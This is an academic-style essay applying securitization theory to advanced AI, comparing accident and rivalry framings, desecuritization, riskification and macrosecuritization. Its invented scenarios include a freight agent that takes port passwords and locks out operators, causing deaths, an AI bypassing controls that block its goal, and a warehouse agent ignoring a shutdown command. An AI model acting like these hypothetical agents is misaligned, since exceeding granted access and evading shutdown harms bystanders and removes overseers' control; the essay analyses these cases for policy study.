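# Securitization theory and the framing of advanced AI as an accident risk

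## How an issue becomes a security issue, and what counts as an accident

Securitization is the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. Desecuritization is the reverse process, in which the issue returns to ordinary political argument and rule-making. Securitization theory is a body of work in international relations about how issues become securitized and what this newly allows governments to do. It developed in the 1990s around the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, mainly through the work of Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, so its adherents are called the Copenhagen School. Scholars have since applied it to terrorism, migration, disease, climate change and artificial intelligence.

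Advanced AI is an awkward case for securitization theory because people describe its dangers in two different ways. Some describe a tool that a rival state might use to attack or dominate. Others use the accident framing, in which a system that its makers cannot reliably control fails in a way they never intended, with results that no one wants and anyone could suffer from. If governments accepted the accident framing, they might stop treating AI as a security issue altogether. They might also treat it as a different kind of security issue, with humanity instead of the nation in danger. Or they might take the talk of accidents as one more reason to outpace the rival. The outcome depends largely on what makes something a security issue and whether a security issue needs an enemy.

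### Security as something people do with words

Securitization theory grew out of a dispute over the meaning of "security". In the 1980s many scholars wanted to extend the term beyond military matters to the environment, welfare and migration. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 chapter, Wæver complained that these reformers and the traditionalists they opposed both assumed that security exists before anyone speaks of it and that more of it is always better. He rejected both assumptions. For Wæver, "security" is a speech act, an utterance that itself performs an action, like making a bet, giving a promise or naming a ship. An official who calls a development a security problem moves it into a special area and claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

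Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built a framework on this idea in *Security* (1998), which treats security as a type of politics that can arise in many fields, military or not. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide that quotes the book extensively, describes the framework's parts. The securitizing actor is whoever declares that something faces an existential threat, usually a minister, a government or another influential member of an elite. The referent object is the thing in danger, which must have "a legitimate claim to survival". It is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or a single species. The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs, who may be the general public or a small circle of generals and cabinet members. Exceptional measures are the steps outside the normal rules that this acceptance makes possible, such as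 secrecy, emergency powers or force.

The claim is only a securitizing move until the audience accepts it. A chief executive who tells a legislature that AI could end humanity has made such a move. If the legislators appear to agree and send a licensing bill to committee, they have taken up the issue without securitizing it.

The requirement of an audience is a change from Wæver's 1995 chapter, in which something is by definition a security problem once elites declare it to be one. Buzan and Wæver's later definition, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, refers to an "intersubjective understanding", meaning one that members of a political community share. Under the 1995 definition, a president's speech about a race for superintelligence would be enough to make the race a security problem, whereas under the later one an analyst has to find out who listened, whether they agreed, and what they then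 allowed.

De Wilde, in *Environmental Security Deconstructed*, describes another role, that of "functional actors", whose behaviour is at issue. When Greenpeace campaigns to save whales, it is the securitizing actor, and the functional actors are the Japanese and Norwegian fishing industries, which it presents as a threat to the survival of a species. AI companies fit this scheme oddly because the warnings are about their conduct, yet their own executives issue some of the loudest warnings.

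The 1998 book places every public issue on a range. An issue is non-politicized when the state does not deal with it and no one debates it in public. It is politicized when it is part of public policy, so governments make decisions about it and allocate money to it. It is securitized when someone presents it as an existential threat that calls for emergency measures outside normal procedure and, strictly, when the audience agrees. An issue's place on this range does not depend on how many people it kills. Traffic accidents kill more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet states manage roads through ordinary law, while after September 2001 they used terrorism to justify mass surveillance, suspended rights and years of war.

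De Wilde and Wæver differ on whether securitizing an issue makes it more political or less. De Wilde calls securitization a stronger form of politicization, because it puts an issue at the top of the agenda. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!", because the security label lets those in power shut down argument. Both can be right, since an issue may get more attention while the room for dissent shrinks. Wæver had in mind the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which could treat almost any unwanted change as a threat to the system's survival, so people who wanted change had to limit their demands to what the regime would tolerate without invoking security. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about whether to call it a security issue, if one worries more about neglect and the other about what frightened governments do.

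The border between the ordinary and the exceptional is also less sharp than the range suggests. De Wilde observes that fire brigades, police forces and armies hold special powers permanently, and that when there is no emergency, arguments about their budgets and working hours are everyday politics. An AI incident team with the legal power to shut down a data centre would be similar. Parliament could create and fund it through normal votes and budgets, and the team could go years without doing anything exceptional.

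### The plot, and what helps it succeed

Securitizing moves tend to follow the same pattern. *Securitisation Theory*, a student introduction from E-International Relations, describes a speaker who stresses (and often exaggerates) the urgency and scale of a threat, describes a point of no return after which nothing else will matter, and offers a way out that lifts the issue above politics. A speaker applying this pattern to AI might argue that a system more capable than its makers could escape their control, that no one could then undo the mistake, and that governments must therefore act now.

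People can use the same threat and deadline to argue for nearly opposite policies, such as stopping everyone from building advanced AI or building it before rivals do. To know which policy a warning about AI supports, a reader has to look at the way out offered in it.

De Wilde argues that people can hardly securitize a risk when nothing can be done about it, and that alarming climate reports lose political force once they show that action would come too late. The same should hold for AI, because a speaker who says that catastrophe is certain gives the audience no measure to approve.

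Making something a security issue takes more than telling the story well. Stritzel notes that the school also uses three "facilitating conditions". Scholars usually state them as follows: the speaker must follow the plot, hold a position of authority, and point at something that listeners already associate with danger, such as tanks on a border or poisoned water. Some speakers have far more authority than others. De Wilde points out that governments can raise taxes, set the agenda and determine what counts as an emergency, whereas private campaigners first have to win media attention. Campaigners who use the language of survival often want only to get an issue politicized.

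Authority can also fail suddenly, which is how Wæver interprets the revolutions of 1989. The regimes of Eastern Europe had long lacked legitimacy, and had always recovered from crises by installing a new leader who called for the restoration of order. In 1989 they still had tanks and police, but the speech act no longer worked because the elites had lost confidence and nobody wanted to be the leader who made that call.

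### Whether a threat needs an enemy

An accident can be the threat in a securitizing move, because the definition of securitization requires an existential threat but not an enemy. De Wilde, who co-wrote the 1998 book, defines an existential threat as an event that would create an emergency for the referent object or destroy it, and such an event can happen without anyone intending it. The framework has an environmental sector, and de Wilde's list of what belongs on the environmental security agenda includes "management disasters" in nuclear energy, oil transport and the chemical industry, alongside famine, epidemics and climate change. The political geographer Simon Dalby likewise counts the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the Bhopal pesticide plant leak among the events that led people to rethink security at the end of the Cold War.

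Wæver, by contrast, argues that it does not make sense to present environmental decline as a security problem. One of his reasons, which he credits to Buzan, is that environmental threats are mostly unintentional. They may be just as serious, but they fall outside what he calls "the realm of will". He describes security as historically the field in which one state tries to impose its will on another and the other resists. Its model is war, in which each side has reason to use everything it has because the other may do the same, whereas a show of resolve has no effect on a warming atmosphere. Wæver says he means the point about will to explain why the step from military security is so large, not to argue against the concept of environmental security.

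The political scientist Daniel Deudney had argued more bluntly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991 that environmental problems have very little in common with violence between states. Disease, ageing and accidents constantly destroy lives and property, he wrote, but we do not think of them as threats to security. States plan violence, mobilizing organizations, procuring weapons and going to war with fairly definite aims, whereas pollution is a side effect of other activities. If there is an enemy in environmental politics, Deudney says, it is "we" and not "they". He was comparing the problems themselves and not studying how people talk about them, but his conclusion fits Wæver's view that institutions that exist to defeat an enemy are poorly suited to an issue that involves no hostile intent.

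According to the University of Tübingen's *Securitisation and the Environment*, a review of the literature, the 1998 book finds that attempts to securitize the environment had not succeeded, at least globally, because they had not gone beyond ordinary politics. Other scholars dispute this. Maria Julia Trombetta holds that the attempts did succeed, since they produced policies that governments would not otherwise have adopted, and that the Copenhagen authors missed this because they were looking for military measures. Rita Floyd finds cases in which a securitizing move led to a quick and effective solution without confrontation. The Tübingen researchers conclude that such moves put climate change firmly on the political agenda but did not produce the uncontested emergency measures of a textbook case.

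Part of this dispute is about what counts as "exceptional", which evidence cannot settle. But both sides accept that securitization can happen without an enemy, and neither reports that warnings about the environment brought the secrecy, emergency rule or force that warnings about enemies have so often led to. The best reading is that securitization does not require an enemy, but that having one makes exceptional measures much easier to adopt.

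I would not carry that reading over to AI without a qualification, one might object, and the objection is fair.

Most of the environmental evidence concerns slow harm, whereas an AI accident could unfold within hours. Wæver reports Buzan's suggestion that military threats came first in security politics because they arrived "very swiftly" and with "a sense of outrage at unfair play". A sudden AI failure would also arrive swiftly, but it would provoke that outrage only if people thought someone had acted unfairly.

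### A power plant and a missile

Gideon Futerman, who has applied securitization theory to AI, uses an example to distinguish harm from threat. Country A builds a coal power plant near its border with country B, and the smoke kills an average of ten of B's citizens every year. If B bombed the plant, most people would think its government had gone mad. But if A fired a missile into B and killed five, serious people would discuss bombing the launch site. B would treat the missile as a security matter, even though the plant kills twice as many people in its first year.

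The two cases differ in speed as well as intention, so it helps to vary each separately. If a sudden explosion at the plant killed fifty people across the border, B would presumably demand compensation, an inquiry and perhaps the plant's closure, but bombing would still look absurd. If an electrical fault set off the missile, the five deaths would also be an accident, but B would have only A's word for that, and B's generals would want to know why they should believe it. B's response seems to depend more on the intention it believes A had than on the speed of the harm.

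Deudney gives another reason why pollution seldom causes wars. Polluting activities usually do harm on both sides of a border. Unlike a missile, they therefore create winners and losers within each country, and the losers in one may side with the losers in the other.

However, the example proves less than it might seem to, because B could decide to strike by counting expected deaths, without any speech act. A state that has fired one missile may fire another, and destroying the launcher may prevent that. Futerman grants that material facts affect how easily an issue becomes a security issue, but holds that social construction decides whether it does. This report needs only the weaker claim that facts about harm can be described in more than one way, and that the description a government accepts affects which responses it will consider.

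### Safety, security and the word "accident"

Engineers often use "safety" to mean protection against unintended harm, which a guard rail provides, and "security" to mean protection against deliberate harm, which a lock provides. AI policy separates accidents from misuse in the same way. If an agent assigned to reduce a factory's energy bill switches off the cooling of a chemical tank, that is an accident, but if a criminal uses the agent to tamper with the tank, that is misuse.

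In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that the categories of accident and misuse leave out structural risk, which comes from the way a technology and its surroundings shape each other. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the system that went wrong or the person who abused it. But two companies might, for example, each cut their testing from six months to six weeks because each expects the other to launch first. No one has misused anything and no system has yet malfunctioned, but the danger has increased for everybody.

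One event can belong to all three categories. Suppose shortened tests let a flawed agent onto the market, a criminal finds the flaw, and the agent then does damage the criminal never planned. Someone who calls this an accident is choosing to describe only part of what happened. If the tests were shortened because rival countries were racing each other, the rivalry is one of the causes of the accident, and anyone who asks why the tests were so short can bring it back into the discussion.

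Some people object to the word "accident". Unlike a burst pipe, an AI system may pursue a goal and get around obstacles, including people who try to stop it. If it bypasses its makers' controls because those controls block its goal, "accident" makes the resulting harm sound more random than it was, even though the makers did not intend it. This matters for Wæver's realm of will because the accident framing removes the hostile human, but listeners may come to see the AI system as the enemy instead, even though it is not a foreign state.

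The other objection is that developers who believe their product has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and go ahead anyway, would be to blame for the catastrophe even if they did not intend it. When a man drives home drunk and kills a cyclist, people usually call him reckless rather than say he merely had an accident, and courts punish him for it. The word "accident" is convenient for the developers because it suggests that nobody is to blame.

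Both objections accurately describe some possible AI disasters, but the accident framing is still worth studying. The term refers to how people present a danger, as an unintended failure that no one wants, whether or not the system was pursuing a goal or its makers were reckless. Studying this framing does require attention to blame, because a finding of recklessness may send a company to court, which is ordinary politics, or it may let one government accuse another of endangering the world.

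### Four questions for telling the difference

The absence of the word "security" is poor evidence that AI has left security politics, since officials can take exceptional steps without using the word and can use it for ordinary things like door locks. The following test draws on parts of the theory but is this report's own, not the Copenhagen School's.

1. Who is said to be threatened? This is the referent object. In 1995 Wæver held that the concept of security refers to the state, so a claim on behalf of humanity already departs from the model, in the direction of what Buzan and Wæver later named macrosecuritization, meaning securitization on a scale above the state.
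2. Does anyone name an enemy? The definition does not require one, but the history of the field makes it likely that a named enemy will pull an issue towards confrontation.
3. Who handles the issue? Deudney contrasts military organizations, which are secretive, hierarchical and centralized, with environmental work, which has to involve nearly everyone who builds, farms or manufactures. E-International Relations similarly asks by whom security comes, as well as for whom and from what.
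4. By what measures? This is the line between normal rules and exceptional ones, and it carries the most weight, because exceptional measures are what a successful securitization justifies.

The answers have to come from what the audience accepted and what governments then did, because a speech alone shows only that someone made a securitizing move. The four answers don't have to agree, and the disagreements are often the interesting part.

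In an invented case, a shipping company in country A runs an AI agent that schedules freight. While trying to clear a backlog, the agent obtains passwords for the traffic-control system of a port in country B and locks out the operators for eleven hours. Two ships collide and six sailors die. The agent also locks out the operators of a port in A, where no one is hurt. These facts are the same in both tellings.

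| Question | Told as an accident | Told as an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who is said to be threatened? | Sailors and ports anywhere that such agents operate | The nation of B |
| Does anyone name an enemy? | No, though the company may be at fault | Yes: A, with the company as its cover |
| Who handles the issue? | Accident investigators, port regulators and courts | The cabinet, the military and the intelligence services |
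| By what measures? | A public report, compensation and new testing rules | A secret inquiry, emergency powers and a strike on A's networks |

People who believe it was an accident will point above all to the lockout in A's own port, because states do not normally sabotage themselves, but others will call that lockout camouflage for an attack. Better logs might settle the argument, but B's government may have to choose its first response before it gets them, and A may not want to give a foreign power the records of a valuable system.

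Suppose that B believes A entirely. Its prime minister calls the collision a tragic accident, names no enemy, and that same night uses emergency powers to order every AI agent off the country's networks, with no vote and no appeal. The second answer looks like ordinary politics, but the fourth does not. If B had instead required advance testing of all such agents, on the grounds that they create conditions that make harm more likely, it would have come closer to what Olaf Corry calls riskification. If the prime minister had said that A's engineers are careless and that B must therefore build more powerful agents before A does, B would again be presenting A as a rival, even though nobody had accused A of intending harm.

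## The case that accident framing returns AI to ordinary politics

If governments came to see the danger of AI as a danger of accidents, they might handle it the way they handle unsafe aircraft or contaminated food. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. An accident has no enemy, because nobody intended it.
2. Every party could suffer one, including the party whose system fails.
3. The remedies are testing, technical standards and incident reporting.
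4. None of these remedies needs emergency powers.

A government that accepts all four has no enemy to fight and no reason to step outside its own rules, so AI goes back to committees, regulators and courts. Most of the material for this argument comes from writers who wanted American officials to worry more about accidents and were not trying to prove the argument itself. Some of them were addressing people whose job is dealing with enemies.

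### What deterrence cannot do

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the national security community. He accepts that the US military will keep seeking technological superiority over every potential adversary, but denies that superiority is the same as security. The main justification for superiority is deterrence, which he calls "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". Fear of retaliation may restrain a hostile government, but it does not prevent software faults.

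Danzig also argues that the pursuit of superiority makes accidents more likely. New technology spreads quickly, so American advances reach other militaries, whose safety standards he expects to be lower and less well funded. More complex systems then interact in more ways. He concludes that the American security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates, that nobody can reliably estimate the risk, and that keeping humans "in the loop" will help less and less. An AI system or pathogen that another country releases by mistake could become as much a problem for the United States as for that country.

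The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which had published Danzig's report, made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019. It argued that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will lead everyone to rush unsafe AI systems into use, endangering themselves as much as their opponents. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) added that military spending on AI was then far too small to count as an arms race in the traditional sense. If both are right, a general who wants to protect the country should first look at whether its own military is adopting AI too hastily.

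Danzig therefore wants the military to shift some of its effort from preparing for hostile acts to planning for inadvertent ones. He also wants the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to design systems that fail with limited damage and recover quickly, because insecure digital networks have shown how costly it is to add protection once everyone depends on a technology. His most demanding recommendation is that the United States help its opponents control their own systems through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties.

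This was an unusual message for its audience. CNAS launched the report with a panel that included a former vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from US military and intelligence research agencies. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded the report, then recommended a further grant of $400,352 so that Danzig could present his ideas to more American officials and to security leaders abroad.

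But even if he persuaded all of them, the military and the intelligence services would still handle AI. They would just do more engineering, more contingency planning and more talking to opponents. Most of that is a matter of budgets and procurement, which de Wilde counts as everyday politics even when an army is involved.

### Databases, testbeds and standards

Civilian agencies have a much larger role in the proposals in *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief for US policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Arnold and Toner sort AI failures into three types and illustrate each with invented cases.

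A failure of robustness occurs when an unfamiliar input makes the system malfunction. Driverless taxis that brake for human faces start stopping short near city buses that carry ads showing Bruce Springsteen's face, causing thousands of collisions. A failure of specification occurs when the system pursues something slightly different from what people wanted. A chip factory tells its software to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line, and the software destroys the chipmaking machines, because the line can't have an outage if there are no chips to package. A failure of assurance occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control the system. Ambulance dispatchers in New York see a program sending patients to the same few hospitals in Queens but don't intervene, because its strange decisions have always worked out before.

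Arnold and Toner recommend that the federal government collect reports of accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aviation. They also want it to fund safety research, develop standards and a national testbed for AI systems, and work with other countries. They would rely on bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Communications Commission. They suggest that preventing accidents could even be a reason to engage with China, since it "faces the same accident risks as other AI powers".

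CSET has since proposed that agencies already managing risk in aviation, communications and finance test incident-reporting tools before the government makes reporting compulsory for systems of concern. They would have many cases to work with, since the number of incidents in which AI caused harm has surged, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025). None of these measures is exceptional in the theory's sense. Congress can pay for a database through a normal budget, and the closest Arnold and Toner's plan comes to secrecy is keeping commercial information in accident reports confidential.

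One of their real examples supports the argument in a way they do not mention. Boeing, an American company, rushed to develop the 737 MAX to compete with an Airbus plane, and its haste led to two crashes that killed hundreds of people in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Investigations and lawsuits followed, and regulators grounded the plane. No government treated the deaths as an American attack, and people who favour the accident framing hope governments will one day treat a failed AI system the same way.

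The brief's subtitle, "An Emerging Threat", looks awkward for anyone who wants to take AI out of threat politics. A defender of the brief could reply that the word "threat" probably doesn't settle much, and securitization theory supports that reply.

Arnold and Toner ask for a testbed rather than exceptional measures. In this they resemble the campaigners de Wilde describes, who often want only to get an issue onto the agenda.

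A submission to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is harder to defend in this way. GCRI, FLI and CHAI (2020), three organizations that work on catastrophic risk and AI safety, urged the commission to take "an expansive view of national security" and to weigh the pursuit of military advantage against dangers such as arms races and harmful accidents. That may have been the best way to get a hearing, but officials who agree that accidents are a national security matter may also conclude that national security agencies should handle them.

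### Hansen's four forms of desecuritization

Officials cannot take an issue out of security politics by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because, as Hansen (2011) points out in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, the announcement still uses the language of threats. The accident framing helps by giving officials something else to talk about. Two governments can compare error rates and test results without first agreeing that neither is dangerous.

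Hansen finds four forms of desecuritization in other scholars' work. They are ideal types, so a real case may combine several. An AI accident framing would have to achieve much more to qualify as some of these forms than as others.

**Change through stabilization** is the form for which Wæver originally developed the concept. Hansen's example is détente, the easing of relations between the Cold War blocs. The two sides recognized each other as legitimate and stopped treating some of their dealings as security matters, though their conflict remained unresolved. This gave people in both blocs more room for politics. For AI, Washington and Beijing would have to accept that each will keep building advanced systems, and then discuss accident prevention regularly, with their rivalry still in the background. Danzig's proposals come close to this, since he wants cooperation with countries he still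 calls opponents. The drawback, as Hansen notes of détente, is that mutual reassurance tends to protect whoever is already in power. Either side could also return to the language of threat at any time.

**Replacement** happens when one issue leaves the security agenda as another joins it. Hansen cites a study of Turkey, whose relations with Syria and Iran moved out of security politics while northern Iraq moved in. Some scholars think this always happens, following the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that a political community cannot exist without an enemy. Accident framing would count as replacement if officials stopped presenting the rival's AI as the threat and substituted another, such as reckless companies or the AI systems themselves.

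Whether that would be an improvement depends on the new threat. Hansen contrasts swapping one hostile state for another with Wæver's idea that post-war Europe treats its own violent past as the threat, which encourages Europeans to examine themselves. Governments that came to fear their own haste in deploying AI would be doing something similar.

**Rearticulation** requires a political solution to the dangers and grievances behind the original securitization. Denmark and the German states, for example, fought over their border region in the nineteenth century. A referendum in 1920, followed by policies for the minorities on each side, made the border an ordinary political matter and eventually one that hardly anyone argues about.

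Accident prevention seems unlikely to achieve this for AI. If China fears that American AI will guide missiles to Chinese targets, better testing does not remove that fear, because a reliable missile is more frightening than one that often misses. The two governments would have to settle what each may do with AI, which the accident framing does not address. At most, cooperation on accidents might build enough trust for them to start negotiating.

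Hansen finds silencing the hardest form to fit into the theory. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, international agencies and their local partners described women who had been soldiers as abductees, camp followers, domestic workers and sex slaves. Male former soldiers seemed to threaten a return to war, so they received money to help them rejoin civilian life. The women dropped out of both the security discussion and the funding.

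Framing AI harms as accidents could silence debate without achieving much. Suppose police arrest the wrong man because of a facial recognition error, and the city calls it a technical fault and sends the software back for repair. No one asks why the police relied on the software, even though no one is treating AI as a security issue. The word "accident" makes it easier to mistake the autonomy of machines for that of the people whose choices drive the harm. Johnson and Verdicchio, whose work *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reviews, warn that debates about AI risk can make this mistake.

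Hansen warns more broadly that making an issue purely technical also removes it from political bargaining. Experts then make choices that the public might have disputed, such as how many deaths are acceptable. She allows that this may sometimes be a useful pause, when an issue is so heavily securitized that any public debate would revive the fear. But the calm may not last. Yugoslavia's government suppressed discussion of the massacres of the Second World War, and in the late 1980s politicians used those massacres to rally people against their neighbours. A technical AI agency would therefore have to publish its findings and answer to a legislature for its work to count as a return to ordinary politics.

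### When the accident could kill everyone

The argument is weakest at its third step, which assumes that people survive the accident and learn from it. Securitization needs a threat to survival, but the threat does not have to come from an enemy. Many people who describe AI danger as accidental, with no hostile state behind it, also say that it could end humanity. In a 2024 interview with *El País*, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described Geoffrey Hinton and others as believing that AI systems "could actually get out of control and destroy humanity".

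The accident framing has a modest version, about unreliable systems, and a catastrophic version, about loss of control. Danzig's subtitle also uses the phrase "loss of control", but he means accidents, emergent effects and sabotage involving military technology, which is closer to the modest version. The four questions have different answers for the two versions.

| | Modest version: unreliable systems | Catastrophic version: loss of control |
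|---|---|---|
| Who is in danger | Patients, passengers, soldiers and bystanders | Humanity |
| Enemy | None | No human enemy, though people may come to see the AI as one |
| Who handles it | Regulators, accident investigators and courts | Regulators if there is time, heads of government and security services if there is not |
| Measures | Testing, standards, incident reports and recalls | Licensing and inspection, or forced shutdowns and secret control of laboratories |

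The modest version can work even in wartime. Near the end of the Gulf War, a Patriot missile defence system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), Army investigators traced the failure to a timing error in the software, which lost precision when the system ran too long without a break. Although Iraq was an enemy and had fired the missile, fixing the Patriot was a job for software engineers, and treating Iraq as a greater threat would not have fixed it.

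Ordinary methods are much harder to apply to the catastrophic version. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from each crash, but no one could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Reports of near misses would still be valuable, but the decisive precautions would have to work the first time, and governments would have to adopt them before anyone could demonstrate the disaster they prevent. A minister who believes the accident may happen this year also has a reason to skip ordinary procedures such as public consultation.

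Audiences may also accept the catastrophic version more readily than its strangeness suggests. *High vs. Low AGI*, a 2025 paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, argues that securitization meets little resistance where people have no direct experience to check the claim against. It contrasts this with fields in which professionals know the technology from their own work. A radiologist can judge a warning about AI that reads scans, but nobody has lived through a catastrophic loss of control, so most people can only decide whether to trust the speaker.

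Talk of extinction need not end in emergency rule. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) treats stories of existential AI risk as securitizing moves, and an audience can reject such a move. If legislators heard that survival was at stake and still chose normal procedure, AI would be handled through ordinary politics, but not because of the catastrophic claim.

The modest version also has weaknesses. A faulty system is easiest to fix when investigators know why it failed. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains that older automated weapons such as the Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace how an input led to an output. Modern AI systems are much harder to trace, and Arnold and Toner say that engineers cannot test them exhaustively either. But a regulator who cannot find the cause of a failure can still regulate crudely, by banning the system from hospitals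 or power plants until its makers can demonstrate that it is safe.

A more serious problem is that a modest failure can happen in a dangerous place. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, an American missile defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar picks them up, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. Szarejko and Arquilla (2021), in *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age*, likewise observe that wars sometimes start with accidents. A commander with six minutes to respond may see an enemy behind an accident, even if an investigator with six months and the logs would find none. Defenders of the accident framing can reply that this is why Danzig wants rivals to agree on reporting systems and contingency plans in advance. This is a good reply, but it makes the first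 step of the argument depend on arrangements that the rivals have to build while they still distrust each other.

To count as desecuritization, the modest version would also have to change how governments treat military AI and the most capable models, the systems people have in mind when they talk about a race. One of Arnold and Toner's scenarios concerns a phone app that misses skin cancers on dark skin. Better testing would save lives, but it would not desecuritize anything, because skin cancer apps were never in security politics. Hansen warns that the concept of desecuritization loses its use if it covers everything that nobody has securitized.

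The modest version of accident framing has some chance of returning AI to ordinary politics, because it appeals to self-interest. An officer who doubts that a targeting system works has a reason to delay it whether or not he trusts China. If enough officers and officials reasoned that way, and their governments then exchanged test methods and incident reports under normal law, part of AI would have moved out of security politics as securitization theory defines it, most likely by stabilization. The catastrophic version cannot do this while its central claim is that humanity may not survive. A researcher who believes that claim but wants AI to be treated politically like aircraft safety would have to campaign on the smaller failures and say less about the one that worries her most.

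## The case that accident framing produces a different kind of security politics

A scientist who warns that AI could escape human control and kill everyone is going beyond ordinary politics, as a general does when he warns about Chinese missiles. But she accuses no one of hostile intent, and the people she wants to save include the Chinese. If governments believed her, they would probably continue to treat AI as a security issue, but they would be trying to prevent an accident that threatens everyone rather than an attack by a rival state.

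Framing AI's dangers as accidents may turn a threat into a risk, which Olaf Corry calls riskification. It may also make humanity, rather than the nation, the thing in danger, which leads to macrosecuritization. Either change can happen without the other. A government can manage AI accidents as a risk to its own people while ignoring the risk to everyone else, and a campaigner can speak for all of humanity but still treat AI as an emergency rather than a risk to be managed.

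### Conditions instead of attackers

By 2012 several scholars had suggested that risk was becoming the new security. In their view, governments were making exceptional measures permanent and using them against dangers that were hypothetical and often less than existential. Corry, in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), replied that turning something into a risk is a separate process from securitization, with its own advantages and dangers, using climate change as his case. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, set out his three contrasts between the two processes.

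A speaker who securitizes an issue points to something outside the referent object that is about to harm it directly, while one who riskifies it points to conditions that make harm possible, which Corry calls "the constitutive causes of harm". There may be many of these conditions, and nobody can say whether or when they will lead to a disaster.

Threats and risks also call for different action. People defend themselves against a threat, but a risk has no attacker to repel, so they govern it mostly by working on the referent object itself, through what Corry describes as "permanent changes aimed at reducing vulnerability".

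Finally, a threat to survival can justify secrecy and action without the usual limits, while a risk justifies precautions such as safety margins. For example, an engineer who expects 40-tonne lorries on a bridge may build it to carry 80 tonnes without anyone first declaring an emergency.

*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) compares both processes with ordinary politics, in which people weigh an issue against other goods. Suppose a country uses AI agents to balance its electricity grid. Its energy minister could describe the danger in three ways.

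| | As a threat | As a risk | As ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | A rival's agents are about to shut down our grid | Our grid depends on agents that nobody can test fully | Our agents cut costs but cause some short outages |
| The action | Find the rival's agents and disable them | Keep manual controls and divide the network so that one failure cannot spread | Choose a limit on outages that customers will pay for |
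| What she can justify | Secret operations and emergency powers | Spare capacity and permanent inspections, even though no agent has failed badly | A rule that parliament can loosen if bills rise too much |

The last two columns are easy to confuse because both can lead to inspections and technical standards. In ordinary politics, safety competes with price from the start. A minister who has riskified the grid asks for the safety margin first, then lets people argue about price within it. Officials may do this without announcing it. Rhinard and colleagues found risk-oriented securitization in climate policy that policymakers presented as "business as usual".

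Dutch flood protection suggests what established riskification looks like. The Netherlands has a Delta Law, a Delta Commissioner and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year until 2032. Mees and Surian (2023), in *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens*, analysed 19 national policy documents, interviewed seven policymakers and experts, and found signs of riskification in water policy. The arrangement is more permanent than an emergency measure and better protected than an ordinary budget item. It also has no enemy. An AI inspectorate with its own law and guaranteed funding would be similar.

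The same documents showed no such signs for heat stress or drought and, according to Mees and Surian, neglected health care and the needs of the people most at risk. The Dutch had been building institutions to protect against water for generations, but had nothing comparable for heat. Riskification may therefore follow the institutions that a country already has. If so, it would be more likely for AI in aircraft and medical devices than for a chatbot that gradually makes its users dependent on it.

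Framing a threat as a risk does not guarantee mild measures. Morsut and Engen cite the lockdowns and compulsory masks of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of riskification, on the grounds that the authorities explained them openly and the public saw them as legitimate. That classification is generous, because a government that orders people to stay at home has left the normal rules behind, even if it explains why. Similarly, if a government shut down every large data centre after a near miss and published all its reasons, the openness would be welcome, but the shutdown would still be an exceptional measure.

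Scholars also disagree about whether riskification is separate from securitization or a weaker form of it. Corry treats the two as separate. Mees and Surian, following earlier work by Thomas Diez and colleagues on climate change, place "riskification" and "threatification" on one continuum and count both as securitization. If a government stopped calling AI a threat and started calling it a risk, Corry would say it had begun a different kind of politics, while on Mees and Surian's account it would only have moved to a weaker form of securitization. Mees and Surian's word lists make their account sound plausible, because the same official can easily say "long-term" and "resilience" in one paragraph and "urgent" and "survival" in the next.

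### Humanity as the thing in danger

The concept of macrosecuritization comes from Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Until then the Copenhagen School had mostly studied the middle level of world politics, where states and other collective units form friendships and enmities. Buzan and Wæver wanted to describe what happens above that level, when people see many smaller dangers as part of one very large one. During the Cold War, for example, a coup in a small country could look like a move in a worldwide struggle even if the officers behind it mainly wanted better pay.

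The large danger does not have to be an enemy. Kristensen and Mortensgaard, in *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, show that the planetary threat of climate change shapes how people see the ice sheet, which now seems both a danger to coastal communities around the world and in danger itself. People could come to interpret AI accidents in a similar way. If they believed that AI might end humanity, they would see a scheduling agent that ignored a shutdown command in a Leipzig warehouse as evidence about everybody's future, and not just as a problem for the warehouse.

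Humanity is nevertheless a weak referent object. Buzan and Wæver had long expected most securitization to happen at the middle level, partly because states and similar groups can easily present each other as threats, and partly because it is hard to find an audience for claims about the whole world. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) draws on this to explain why states and civilizations are more durable referent objects. A state faces a clearly defined other, which strengthens the sense of who "we" are, but humanity as a whole has no such other.

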